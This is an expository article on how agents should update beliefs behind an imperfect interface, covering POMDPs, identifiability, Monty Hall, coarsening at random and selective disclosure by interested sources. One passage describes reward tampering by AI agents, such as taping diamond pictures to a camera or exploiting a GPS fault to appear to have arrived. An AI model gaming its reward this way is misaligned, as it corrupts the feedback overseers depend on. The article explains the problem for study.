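# Learning and belief when an agent sees the world only through an interface

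## The agent, the world and the interface between them

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot, a program that trades shares, or a language model that can run commands on a computer. No agent observes the state of the world directly. A robot gets camera images, a doctor gets test results and the patient's account, and a language model gets whatever text a person or program gives it. The interface is everything that stands between the state of the world and what the agent receives. It may contain an intermediary, which is a person, program or rule that decides what passes through.

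How an agent should learn behind an interface is a question for probability theory (what to believe), decision theory (what to do about it) and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical score, the reward. All three can use the same model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Karl Johan Åström described its general form in 1965, and operations researchers developed it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a widely used account for artificial intelligence.

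### The parts of the model

Suppose a factory machine is either sound or broken, and a program decides each day whether to ship or scrap the machine's output. The program cannot look inside the machine, but it has a sensor that shows "sound" or "broken" and is right 80% of the time.

The machine's condition is the hidden state, s. Shipping and scrapping are the actions, a. The transition rule, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The observation function, O(o | s′, a), gives the probability of each observation o after the agent has taken action a and the world has moved to s′. Here the probability is 0.8 for the correct reading and 0.2 for the wrong one, whichever action the program took. The true reward, R(s, a), is how good the outcome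 is by the designer's standard. It could be +1 for shipping from a sound machine, −1 for shipping from a broken one and 0 for scrapping.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on its history of observations. The history matters because the latest observation is often ambiguous. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building where one corridor junction can look like another. A robot that reacts only to its current view will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Their model also doesn't distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because most actions do some of both. For example, a robot that drives into a wall learns that it was in a dead end.

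Regret measures how well a policy does. It is the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in:

Regret after n steps = (expected true reward of the best policy for this world) − (expected true reward of the agent)

If the machine is sound and stays sound, the best policy ships every day and earns 1 a day. A program that scraps the first three days' output while it is undecided, then ships every day, has a regret of 3.

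### From observations to beliefs

The agent's belief state, b, is its probability distribution over hidden states, given all it has seen and done. After each action and observation the agent updates it. First it predicts, using the transition rule to work out where the world has probably moved:

p(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Then it weights each state by how probable the new observation is there, and divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one:

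b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) p(s′) / Σₓ O(o | x, a) p(x)

Suppose the machine's condition does not change from day today, so the prediction step changes nothing, and the program starts with a belief of 0.5 that the machine is sound. The sensor then shows "sound". The weight for a sound machine is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, the weight for a broken one is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the new belief is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. A second "sound" gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Each "sound" reading multiplies the odds that the machine is sound by four. The expected reward from shipping rises from 0 to 0.6 after the first reading and to about 0.88 after the second.

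The second increase in belief assumes that the sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next. If the display just repeats yesterday's reading, the second "sound" adds no information and the belief should stay at 0.80.

The prediction step matters when the world can change between readings. Suppose a sound machine breaks overnight with probability 0.1, and a broken machine stays broken. The belief that the machine is sound then falls from 0.80 to 0.72 before the second reading, which raises it to about 0.91, compared with 0.94 if the machine could not break. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, warn that leaving out prediction gives a wrong belief whenever the state can change; an earlier version of their algorithm left it out by mistake.

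An agent can learn from an observation even if it looks the same as the last one. Kaelbling and colleagues describe four squares in a row, with a goal on the third and the other three identical in appearance. A robot is equally likely to start on any of those three. It tries to move east, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, except that a blocked move at either end of the row leaves it where it is. If it does not see the goal after one attempt, it assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 to squares one, two and four. If it still does not see the goal after a second attempt, the probability that it is on square four rises to 0.736, so it is now fairly sure where it is.

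A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the history that is relevant to the present state, so an agent can discard the history. Finding the best action for each belief is a separate and much harder problem, even when the agent knows the whole model. Language-model agents typically do neither calculation explicitly. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe these agents' policies as mapping the text of a history to an action, so two histories that justify the same belief can produce different actions because they are worded differently. When they had an outside program compute the belief on two test problems and showed the language model only the result, the model earned more reward and the beliefs were better calibrated. However, the program was given T and O, which nobody can supply in most real settings.

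### Four things an interface can do

An interface can hide part of the world. A driver's blind spot, for example, hides a patch of road whether or not there is a car in it. In the model, hiding means several states give the same observations, as the blank squares do.

The intermediary can also select what to reveal. An estate agent's photographs of a house may all be genuine but leave out the damp bedroom because it is damp. The omission depends on what the missing photograph would have shown, so it is evidence for anyone who knows the protocol, the rule by which the intermediary chooses what to reveal.

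An interface can also give false information. If a seller winds back a car's odometer, the buyer reads the wrong mileage. The error need not be intended, as with the factory sensor, which gives wrong readings 20% of the time. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) draw a similar distinction between incomplete observations, such as when one object blocks the view of another, and unreliable ones, such as those affected by sensor noise.

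Lastly, the agent's own actions can affect what comes through the interface. A manager who announces a visit to a shop finds it tidy, and learns little about the shop on other days. The a in O(o | s′, a) represents this dependence on the agent's action. When an agent's behaviour makes its own observations or feedback misleading, this is called tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a simulated agent that can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens.

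Real interfaces mix these effects, and a POMDP can represent all of them, since the observation function can be any rule and the hidden state can include the intermediary's habits. An agent with the right observation function will hold beliefs that are as accurate as the evidence permits. It may still be very uncertain, because a correct model of a blind spot does not show what is in it. A wrong observation function does the most harm, because it makes the agent confident and mistaken. It is therefore important whether an agent can learn from its data what its interface is doing.

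### When no amount of data is enough

A program that sees a machine only through a sensor sometimes cannot learn whether the machine is sound. In one possible world, the machine is sound and the sensor is right 80% of the time. In another, the machine is broken and the sensor's wires are crossed, so it is right only 20% of the time. In both worlds the sensor shows "sound" on 80% of days. If the program sees nothing except the sensor, and nothing it does affects the readings, a thousand days of data are equally probable in either world. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the worlds by the ratio of those probabilities, which is 1, so the odds don't change.

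The principle of identifiability is that no amount of data can distinguish two worlds that produce the same distribution of observations under every policy, so only prior assumptions can. If crossing the wires would not change the distribution of readings under any policy, a program that starts 99% sure that nobody has crossed them will stay 99% sure for ever. That belief may well be sensible, but the readings are no evidence for it.

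The program receives the same observations in both worlds, so whatever its policy, it behaves the same way on average in both. If it ships on a fraction f of days, its average regret against the best policy is 1 − f a day in the first world and f a day in the second. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds its regret averages half a unit or more a day, however long it runs.

"Under every policy" is a strong condition, and data from one policy can fail to separate worlds that another policy would separate at once. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove that if two models agree on every history the data-gathering policy can produce, the odds between them stay at their prior value however much data is collected. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. Their example is a small maze with two actions,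 "wait" and "run". Waiting shows "left" or "right" with equal probability. In one model, the maze stores the first result and running shows it again. In the other, running shows a new random result. An agent that always waits will never learn which maze it is in, even though it passes through every memory state in the first model. If the agent's first wait showed "left" and a later run shows "right", that single run rules out the model with memory.

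The same thing happens outside mazes. Murjani and Patel describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. The planner's records include the route and its late deliveries, but the planner cannot tell from them whether lateness persists into the next period, because the rule prevents the one shipment that would test it. An agent can cure this kind of ignorance by trying something else, but it cannot discover the crossed wires that way unless somebody opens the machine and so changes the interface.

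*Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) gives a less contrived-looking pair of systems, each with three hidden states. The hidden states move differently in the two systems, but every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities of observations in both. An agent that confuses the two systems can still predict what it will see next just as well. The confusion becomes a problem when someone wants the agent to bring about a particular hidden state, because the data do not determine which state that is.

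An agent can learn T and O under some conditions. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in an agent's estimates of them. In the simpler of its two cases, it assumes that different distributions over hidden states always lead to different distributions of observations, which requires at least as many possible observations as states. It also requires the agent to keep trying every action and the world to keep revisiting every state. Even then, the agent can recover T and O only up to a relabelling of the hidden states. The labels make no difference to predicting observations, but the factory owner needs them because the two worlds with the sensor differ by such a relabelling. The state that usually shows "sound" is the sound machine in one world and the broken machine in the other.

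If the agent has the correct observation function, it also has the labels. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) gives a learning method for this case, with regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A hundred times as many steps lead to about ten times as much regret, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero, whereas with the crossed wires it never shrinks.

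### Reward comes through the interface too

So far the program has been given the value of shipping in each state but not the outcome of any shipment. Suppose it now receives the true reward after each day. One shipment would be enough to distinguish the two worlds, since +1 means the machine is sound and −1 means it is broken. Reward is therefore evidence about the world like any other observation, and the formal literature often treats it that way. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) combines each observation and its reward into a single "percept", and Murjani and Patel include the reward in the observation.

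The agent, however, receives a number computed and delivered by some process, and that number may differ from the true reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the reward the designer intends from the observed reward, which the agent receives. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Simulators usually hide this problem by giving the agent a reward channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (2020), a platform for building test environments, instead sends feedback through registers made of objects in the simulation, so an agent can change the value it later learns from by pushing a block.

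Reward corruption is a systematic difference between observed and true reward. It arises in the factory if the designer, who also cannot see inside the machine, rewards the program according to the sensor: +1 for shipping on a day when it shows "sound", and −1 for shipping when it shows "broken". The average observed reward for shipping every day is then 0.6 a day in both worlds. The true reward is +1 a day in the first world but −1 in the second, where nothing in the program's experience gives it a reason to stop. The square-root guarantee for known observation functions does not prevent this, because it defines reward as a function of the observation. It limits the loss of true reward only where observed and true reward agree.

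An agent can also infer the wrong task from correct rewards if it cannot tell which states earned them. Jeen and colleagues studied agents that first learn how a simulated body moves, then infer their task from a small set of examples correctly labelled with rewards. When the part of the system that infers the task received noisy observations instead of the true states, it attached the rewards to the wrong situations and the agent pursued the wrong task. Adding a memory of past observations and actions recovered much of the lost performance, as one would expect when the noise varies from moment to moment.

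Shaw and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem when they tried to steer a planner to the middle of a simulated hallway by rewarding the observations typical of that spot. In one version of the hallway, a planner completely uncertain of its position expected the same mix of observations as one in the middle, so both situations earned the same expected reward. The planner kept taking needless actions that reset its position. Rewarding the hidden state itself fixed this, once the planner had learned a model good enough to identify that state.

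## Updating on observations that a rule selected

An agent can form wrong beliefs even if everything it hears is true. When an intermediary chooses what to reveal, the reported fact rules out some states of the world. The choice to report that fact can also be evidence, because it may be more probable in some of the remaining states than in others. Naive updating uses only the reported fact. Its best-known failure is the Monty Hall problem, which Steve Selvin posed in 1975 and Marilyn vos Savant made famous in a magazine column in 1990.

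A contestant on a game show picks door 1 of three. One door has a car behind it and the other two have goats. The host knows where the car is and always opens a door that has a goat behind it and that the contestant did not pick. He opens door 3 and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2. If the car was equally likely to be behind each door, naive updating rules out door 3 and gives each of the others a probability of 1/2, so there seems to be no reason to switch.

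The full calculation needs the probability that the host opens door 3 in each case. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 3, he cannot. If it is behind door 1, he has a choice, and q is the probability that he then opens door 3. Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, multiplies the equal prior odds by these probabilities. The odds of door 2 against door 1 become 1 to q, so

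P(switching wins | host opens door 3) = 1 / (1 + q)

The contestant sees a goat behind door 3 whatever the value of q, but the chance that switching wins depends on q. If the host tosses a fair coin, q = 1/2 and switching wins with the familiar probability of 2/3. If q = 0, the host avoids door 3 whenever he can. By opening it he in effect admits that he had no choice, as *Monty Hall problem revisited once more* (2018) puts it, and switching is certain to win. If q = 1, he opens door 3 whenever he can, switching wins half the time, and naive updating happens to be right.

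The overall success rate of switching does not depend on q. The host opens door 3 with probability (1 + q)/3, and switching then wins with probability 1/(1 + q). He opens door 2 with probability (2 − q)/3, and switching then wins with probability 1/(2 − q). For each door, the two probabilities multiply to 1/3, so a contestant who always switches wins two times in three. She can know this without knowing q, which she would need to calculate her chance of winning after a particular door opens.

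Naive updating can also go wrong when nobody deliberately selects the observation. *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) describes someone who throws a fair die out of sight and then announces either "it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}" or "it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}". If the die shows 3 or 4, both announcements are true, and a fair coin toss decides which one the thrower makes. In 6,000 throws, each face comes up about 1,000 times. All the 1s and 2s lead to {1, 2, 3, 4}, but only about 500 of the 3s and 500 of the 4s do, so the thrower announces that set about 3,000 times. Given that announcement, the correct probabilities for faces 1 to 4 are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but naive updating gives each face 1/4.

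### Naive and sophisticated spaces

The rules of probability are not at fault here. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, trace the error to conditioning in too small a space. Their naive space contains only the possible states of the world, such as the three positions of the car. Their sophisticated space contains every possible combination of a state and what the agent observes in it. In the game show there are four:

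- the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 2, with probability (1 − q)/3
- the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 3, with probability q/3
- the car is behind door 2 and the host opens door 3, with probability 1/3
- the car is behind door 3 and the host opens door 2, with probability 1/3

Conditioning on "the host opens door 3" keeps the middle two cases and again gives 1/(1 + q). Conditioning on "the car is not behind door 3" keeps the first three cases, including one where the host opened a different door.

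The mistake is easier to see in the older three prisoners puzzle. Two of three prisoners will be executed, and prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. Naive updating lowers a's probability of execution from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. If that were right, he could have lowered it before asking. An agent's current probability must equal the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, so an update that moves it in the same direction after every possible answer must be wrong for at least one of them.

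Working in the sophisticated space has drawbacks. The agent needs the probability of each message in each state, which the jailer story does not include. The space can also be huge. Grünwald and Halpern give the example of a computer system that tracks which of 100 people have a disease. This already requires 2¹⁰⁰ states, before including the messages the system might receive, such as "at least 7 people have the disease". It would therefore be useful to know when the small space is good enough.

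### Coarsening at random

Naive updating is right when the choice of message carries no extra information. A message satisfies "coarsening at random" if it is equally likely in all the states it leaves open that have positive prior probability. Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin introduced the condition in 1991 for statistical data that record a range instead of an exact value.

The proof takes one line. Messages are true, so the agent can receive message U only in states belonging to U. For any state w in U, Bayes' rule gives

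P(w | message U) = c P(w) / Σₓ c P(x) = P(w) / P(U), where x runs over U

The c cancels, leaving P(w)/P(U), which is the naive answer. Conversely, if naive updating gives the right answer for every w in U, then by Bayes' rule, the probability of the message in each of those states is P(message U)/P(U), which does not depend on w.

Messages that never overlap, such as answers to a question about decade of birth, always pass this test, because each state leads to exactly one message and c = 1. Grünwald and Halpern prove that having no overlap is the only arrangement in which the condition holds whatever the probabilities are. Suppose the contestant had named door 3 herself and the host had to open it, whatever was behind it. The possible messages would be "the car is behind door 3" and "the car is behind door 1 or 2", which do not overlap. If a goat appeared, each remaining door would have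 a probability of 1/2.

Coarsening at random usually fails when messages overlap. A throw of 1 always leads to the announcement {1, 2, 3, 4}, so the condition requires that a 3 always lead to it too. But a throw of 5 always leads to {3, 4, 5, 6}, so a 3 would also always have to lead to that set, and no protocol can do both. With two overlapping messages that both sometimes occur, the condition can hold only if the states common to both have a total probability of 0 or 1. With three messages, Grünwald and Halpern find four special arrangements that allow it. In one of them, a host opens one of the two goat doors before the contestant has picked a door. If he chooses by a fair coin toss, naive updating is right, and each remaining door has a probability of 1/2.

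Coarsening at random is more common where something other than the state of the world decides what the agent will measure. It holds, for example, when an agent picks one of several sensors at random, independently of the state, and each sensor's possible readings do not overlap. Grünwald and Halpern extend this procedure so that it can discard some readings and start again, as long as the chance of a discard is the same in every state. They prove that the extended procedure generates every case of coarsening at random and nothing else.

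Statisticians often assume the condition because it makes missing data manageable. In a drug trial where some patients drop out, it means that the drug's effect has the same distribution among those who left as among those who stayed. Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins proved in 1997 that an agent can never refute the condition from the messages alone, because any distribution of messages could come from some world that satisfies it. For the die, that would be a world in which 3 and 4 never come up, so an agent can reject the condition only because it already knows that the die is fair.

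### Messages that state probabilities

Some messages change probabilities without ruling anything out. A laboratory might report an 80% chance that an infection is bacterial and a 20% chance that it is viral. Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, handles this by setting the two totals to the reported values and keeping the proportions within each group. If the message gives probability αᵢ to each of several non-overlapping groups Uᵢ that cover all the possibilities, then

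P′(V) = Σᵢ αᵢ P(V | Uᵢ)

Grünwald and Halpern show that Jeffrey conditioning agrees with conditioning in the sophisticated space exactly when a version of coarsening at random holds within each group. The laboratory must be equally likely to issue a given report whichever bacterium is responsible, and likewise for the viruses. If one bacterium tends to produce clear results and another ambiguous ones, a report of "80%" is evidence for the second, and Jeffrey conditioning does not take this into account. This condition is harder to satisfy than the original one, but when every report concerns the same groups, some assignment of probabilities to states and reports always satisfies it.

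A more general method is to pick the distribution P′ that fits the message and has the smallest relative entropy, Σ P′(w) log(P′(w)/P(w)), to the old distribution P. Jeffrey conditioning is a special case. The method can give strange results. In a problem by Bas van Fraassen, a soldier called Judy Benjamin is lost and thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Her headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in Red's headquarters area. The message seems irrelevant to whether she is in Red or Blue territory, but minimising relative entropy raises the probability of Blue from 0.50 to about 0.53. This happens because the uneven odds within Red add to the relative entropy, and they add less when Red has a lower probability.

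Any odds other than 1 to 1 would also have raised the probability of Blue, so Judy would be like the prisoner whose belief moves the same way after every answer. Teddy Seidenfeld proved in 1986 that no sophisticated space reproduces this update. Grünwald and Halpern find the same problem with simpler messages that give the probabilities of two overlapping sets. Relative-entropy updating can be right for both of two such messages only in the rare cases where it reduces to Jeffrey conditioning. But it comes close to the correct update when the message is the average of a large sample.

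### Keeping every protocol possible

An agent that doesn't know the protocol could avoid guessing it by computing the posterior under every protocol that could have produced the message and keeping the whole range. De Cooman and Zaffalon (2004) take this approach in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*. In the game show, q could be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability that switching wins is anywhere from 1/2 to 1.

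The range can be too wide to be useful. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, a test detects it without error, and one patient's result is missing. Naive updating leaves the probability of disease at 1%. But the patient certainly has the disease if only positive results go missing, and certainly doesn't if only negative ones do. If we don't know why results go missing, the range is 0 to 1. De Cooman and Zaffalon prove that this happens whenever no state makes the message certain. Any state that fits the message could then be the only one that produces it, so the prior has no effect on the range.

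Their conservative updating rule is more informative when the doctor has other evidence besides the missing test result. The doctor computes the probability of each diagnosis for every possible value of the missing result, and prefers one diagnosis to another only if it is more probable in every case. If the disease would have a probability of 0.9 after a positive result and 0.6 after a negative one, the doctor can diagnose it without the result. This assumes that once the doctor knows all the test values, the fact that one went missing is no further evidence about the disease. Later information about why results go missing can narrow the set of acceptable diagnoses, but it cannot add one that the rule had excluded.

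Under the rule, one action is strictly better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every protocol. De Cooman and Zaffalon conclude that the contestant should remain undecided, because the two doors are equally good if q = 1. That seems too cautious for this game, since switching is never worse and is better for any smaller q. They acknowledge that the contestant should be willing to switch for any payment, however small. Indecision is easier to justify if the host may also decline to open a door, because he might then open door 3 only when the car is behind door 1, in which case switching always loses.

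### Preparing for the worst protocol

Van Ommen and colleagues get a single answer by treating the problem as a game. A quizmaster sees a state drawn with known probabilities and sends a true message about it, and a contestant then states a probability for each possible state. The contestant wants the forecast with the smallest expected loss against the worst protocol the quizmaster could use. The resulting limit on expected loss holds for any truthful protocol, although few real intermediaries try to be as uninformative as possible. Intermediaries with a stake in the answer need a separate analysis.

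With the die, the contestant can protect herself by giving a 3 the same probability whichever set she hears. Suppose she assigns 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6 to the outcomes in {1, 2, 3, 4}, and 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3 to those in {3, 4, 5, 6}. A 3 then has probability 1/6 either way, so when it comes up, the quizmaster gains nothing by choosing one set over the other. Under this condition, which Van Ommen and colleagues call "reverse coarsening at random", a state has the same probability after every message the quizmaster uses that contains it. Ordinary coarsening at random instead requires a message to have the same probability in every state it contains.

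Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened loses −log₂ p bits. Naive updating always gives 1/4 to the true face, so it loses 2 bits a throw. The minimax forecast loses log₂ 3 bits on four of the six faces and log₂ 6 bits on the other two. Its average loss is about 1.92 bits, which is 0.08 bits less than naive updating under every protocol. A contestant who knew the protocol would lose between 1.58 and 1.92 bits on average, so not knowing it adds at most a third of a bit to her average loss.

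| What the agent wants to know | Naive | Every protocol | Minimax (logarithmic loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does switching win, after door 3 opens? | 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | 2/3 |
| Is the throw a 3, after {1, 2, 3, 4}? | 1/4 | 0 to 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Is the patient ill, if the result is missing? | 0.01 | 0 to 1 | 0.01 |

The last row shows a weakness of the minimax answer. The least informative thing a quizmaster can do with test results is to withhold them all, and the best forecast is then the prior of 1%. If only positive results go missing, however, every patient with a missing result is ill, and the forecast is badly wrong for each of them. The guarantee still holds because it limits only the average loss over all patients, and the healthy ones now have results showing that they are healthy. The range from 0 to 1 contains the truth in this case, but it does not help the doctor find it.

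The minimax answer can also depend on the scoring rule. Van Ommen and colleagues alter the game show by splitting one of the doors the host can open into two, each with half the original probability of hiding the car. Under logarithmic loss, the contestant should give her own door a probability of 1/3 whatever the host opens. Under Brier loss, which adds up squared errors, she should give it about 0.38 after one message and 0.28 after the other. The answer is the same for a wide range of symmetric scoring rules if every message leaves at most two possibilities, or if every message rules out exactly one. The original game meets both conditions. They also prove that, after one removes redundant messages and splits the problem into independent parts, the only other structures that guarantee this agreement are certain generalisations of the "rules out exactly one" case, called matroids.

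Gill uses a minimax argument to justify only the action, without assuming anything about the host's habits. A contestant who picks her first door at random and then switches wins with probability 2/3, however the host hides the car and chooses which door to open. No strategy can guarantee more, because if the host makes both choices at random, no contestant can win with probability above 2/3.

### Putting a prior on the protocol

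A Bayesian agent can treat the protocol as another unknown. In a single show, only the prior mean of q matters, because it is the agent's probability that a host with a choice opens door 3. If the prior is symmetric between the two doors, this mean is 1/2 and switching wins with probability 2/3.

An easy mistake is to average 1/(1 + q) over the prior. If q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this gives about 0.69, which is wrong because the open door is evidence that q is high. Weighting each q by the probability that door 3 opens restores the answer of 2/3. Gill recounts that a widely cited 1991 paper by Morgan and colleagues mishandled the symmetric prior, and that the error went unnoticed for nearly 20 years.

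The main advantage of a prior is that it lets the agent learn from experience. Suppose the contestant starts with every value of q equally likely and has seen ten shows in which the player picked door 1 and the car was there. The host opened door 3 in nine of them. Her expected value of q rises to 10/12, and the probability that switching wins after door 3 opens falls to 6/11, or about 0.55. An agent that keeps every possible prior, including those that are certain of one value of q, learns almost nothing from the same shows. The shows rule out q = 0 and q = 1, but a prior that is certain of any value in between stays the same.

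Van Ommen and colleagues point out that their minimax answer is equivalent to a particular prior over protocols. But in the game with the split door, changing the scoring rule changes this prior, although the scoring rule is no evidence about how the host behaves. This counts against using the minimax answer as a belief, even where it is a sensible way to limit losses.

The obvious objection to a single prior is that the agent may have no grounds for it. De Cooman and Zaffalon argue that an agent which picks one anyway presents an arbitrary choice as a preference. Gill objects to assuming uniform distributions by default, and blames the habit of filling gaps with standard distributions for errors as serious as the wrongful conviction of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk. In the missing-test example, a prior that treats positive and negative results alike gives a 1% probability of disease, exactly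 as naive updating does, so an agent can nominally model the protocol without changing its conclusion.

The remedy is for the agent to use what it knows and check how much its conclusion depends on what it doesn't know. James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Daniel Scharfstein developed one such method in 1999. It puts a prior on a number that measures how far the data depart from coarsening at random. For the missing test, this number could be how many times more likely a positive result is to go missing than a negative one. If it is 10, the probability of disease is about 9%. If treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 5%, the doctor only has to judge whether the number is greater than about 5.2.

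## Updating on truthful evidence from an interested source

Fraud laws can stop a salesman, a lawyer or a drug company from lying, but they leave each free to choose which facts to mention. Each wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion, and that motive distorts what the listener hears. But the motive is also a clue to the protocol, because a listener who knows what the speaker wants can often infer which facts the speaker would omit.

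In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer truthfully points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the arguer has enough such signs to choose from, a listener who takes each one at face value can end up believing almost anything.

Yudkowsky's simpler example is a coin that comes up heads either two times in three or one time in three, with equal prior probability. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. The correct posterior depends on how the speaker chose those flips:

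| How the speaker chooses what to report | Odds that the coin favours heads | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Picks three flips before seeing any results | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| Looks for heads and names three of them at random | 1.4 to 1 | 0.59 |
| Names every head | 1 to 16 | 0.06 |

Each head that the neutral speaker reports doubles the odds that the coin favours heads. An advocate who looks for three heads will find them 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads, but also 70% of the time if it favours tails, so finding them is weak evidence. A speaker who always reports every head, and reports three, has in effect also reported seven tails.

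A fixed number of favourable items is weaker evidence when the advocate had more items to choose from. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) describes a coin that comes up heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips still produce about 100 tails, which a selective reporter can list one by one. Suppose a listener is comparing this coin with one that comes up tails 99% of the time. If the listener thinks the reporter is impartial, hearing about 100 tails would multiply the odds in favour of the wrong coin by 99¹⁰⁰.

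Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake of ignoring an argument because an advocate made it. Odds of 1.4 to 1 are still better than even. People who dislike an argument usually know their own side's best points already, so hearing the other side gives them no reason to think their own side has more evidence they haven't seen. They should count the facts they have just heard. Someone who is new to a question and has heard only one side has more reason to be suspicious.

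### Silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that a sceptical listener can sometimes learn the whole truth from an advocate. Suppose used cars have grades from 1 to 5, all equally common. Every seller has a certificate stating the car's grade and can show or hide it but not forge it. Buyers pay a price equal to the grade they expect.

If no seller showed a certificate, buyers would pay the average, 3. Sellers of cars with grades 4 and 5 would do better by showing theirs. Once they do, a car without a certificate must have grade 1, 2 or 3, so its price falls to 2, and sellers with grade 3 now gain by showing theirs. The price without a certificate then falls to 1.5, so sellers with grade 2 show theirs too. Only grade 1 remains, and its sellers get a price of 1 whether or not they show a certificate. Economists call this process unravelling.

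The buyers could derive the protocol from the sellers' motives without knowing it in advance. To do so, they had to know that every seller had a certificate, that showing it was free, and that sellers always wanted a higher price. They also had to draw the right conclusion from silence. If they treated silence as uninformative, they would keep paying 3, and sellers with grades 1 and 2 would keep hiding their certificates.

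Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops early if some sellers have nothing to show. Suppose half of all sellers have no certificate, whatever the grade of their car. Sellers with grades 1 and 2 can hide among them. The silent sellers' cars average about grade 2.57, so sellers with grade 3 still prefer to show their certificates. Sellers hiding a bad certificate gain at the expense of those without a certificate, whose cars are worth 3 on average but are valued at about 2.57.

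### When the listener doesn't know how much evidence exists

Dye's seller has one piece of evidence or none. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, studies a source with so much data that chance variation in it is negligible. The source can delete any of its observations but cannot invent new ones, and only it knows how many there were originally. It wants the receiver to have the highest possible opinion of whatever the data describe.

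One of Gao's examples is a program that predicts rain. On a typical day, the good version and the poor version produce these results with the following probabilities:

| Result | Good program | Poor program |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicts a dry day | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Correctly predicts rain | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Predicts rain on a dry day | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fails to predict rain | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A poor program's 900 results consist of 360 correct predictions of dry days, 180 correct predictions of rain, 270 false alarms and 90 misses. By deleting 300 of them, the developer can publish 360, 120, 60 and 60, in the same order, which are the proportions a good program would produce. The deleted results are 60 correct predictions of rain and 240 errors.

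The correct predictions of dry days run out first, so they limit how large a convincing dataset the developer can publish. The poor program needs 0.6/0.4 = 3/2 times as much data as a good one to publish the same dataset. In general, the factor is the largest ratio between the probabilities of any result under the better and the worse state:

r = max over results d of P(d | better state) / P(d | worse state)

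Suppose customers think good and poor programs are equally common. They expect a program to produce between 0 and 1,000 results, with 500 the most likely number and the probability falling in a straight line on either side. If they see 300 results in the good program's proportions, their probability that the program is good should be 0.31, down from 0.5, because most developers who publish so few results have deleted some. The probability is 0.57 for 500 results and 0.73 for 600. It reaches 1 at 667, because a poor program would have needed more than 1,000 results to publish that many.

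A developer with a good program but only 300 results therefore suffers from customers' suspicion, even after publishing all of them. A developer with a poor program and 900 results gains by publishing only 600. In each case, customers' beliefs are correct on average, but they cannot tell the developer from others who publish the same data.

Gao proves that this outcome approaches full disclosure as uncertainty about the amount of data shrinks to zero. Customers become more sceptical of any given dataset if they expect sources to have more data. An outside observer cannot detect deletions from the published data alone, because sources always publish something that could be a complete dataset. The observer also needs some idea of how much data there should have been. The game has other equilibria, but Gao selects the one in which sources publish everything unless they can gain by hiding something,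 which is also the best equilibrium for the receiver.

More detailed records make deletion harder. Suppose the correct predictions of dry days were split into cloudy and clear days, and the good program scored 0.3 on each while the poor one scored 0.1 on cloudy days and 0.3 on clear days. The factor r would rise from 3/2 to 3, and the developer with 900 results could publish only 300 that looked good. Gao proves that splitting results this way never makes the receiver worse off.

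With more than two levels of quality, the developer of a better program can make a worse impression. Gao adds a medium program that fails to predict rain on only 5% of days. Among 1,000 results, its developer has 50 such failures, enough to imitate 500 results from a good program. The poor program's developer has more of these failures and can imitate 667 results, which makes a better impression.

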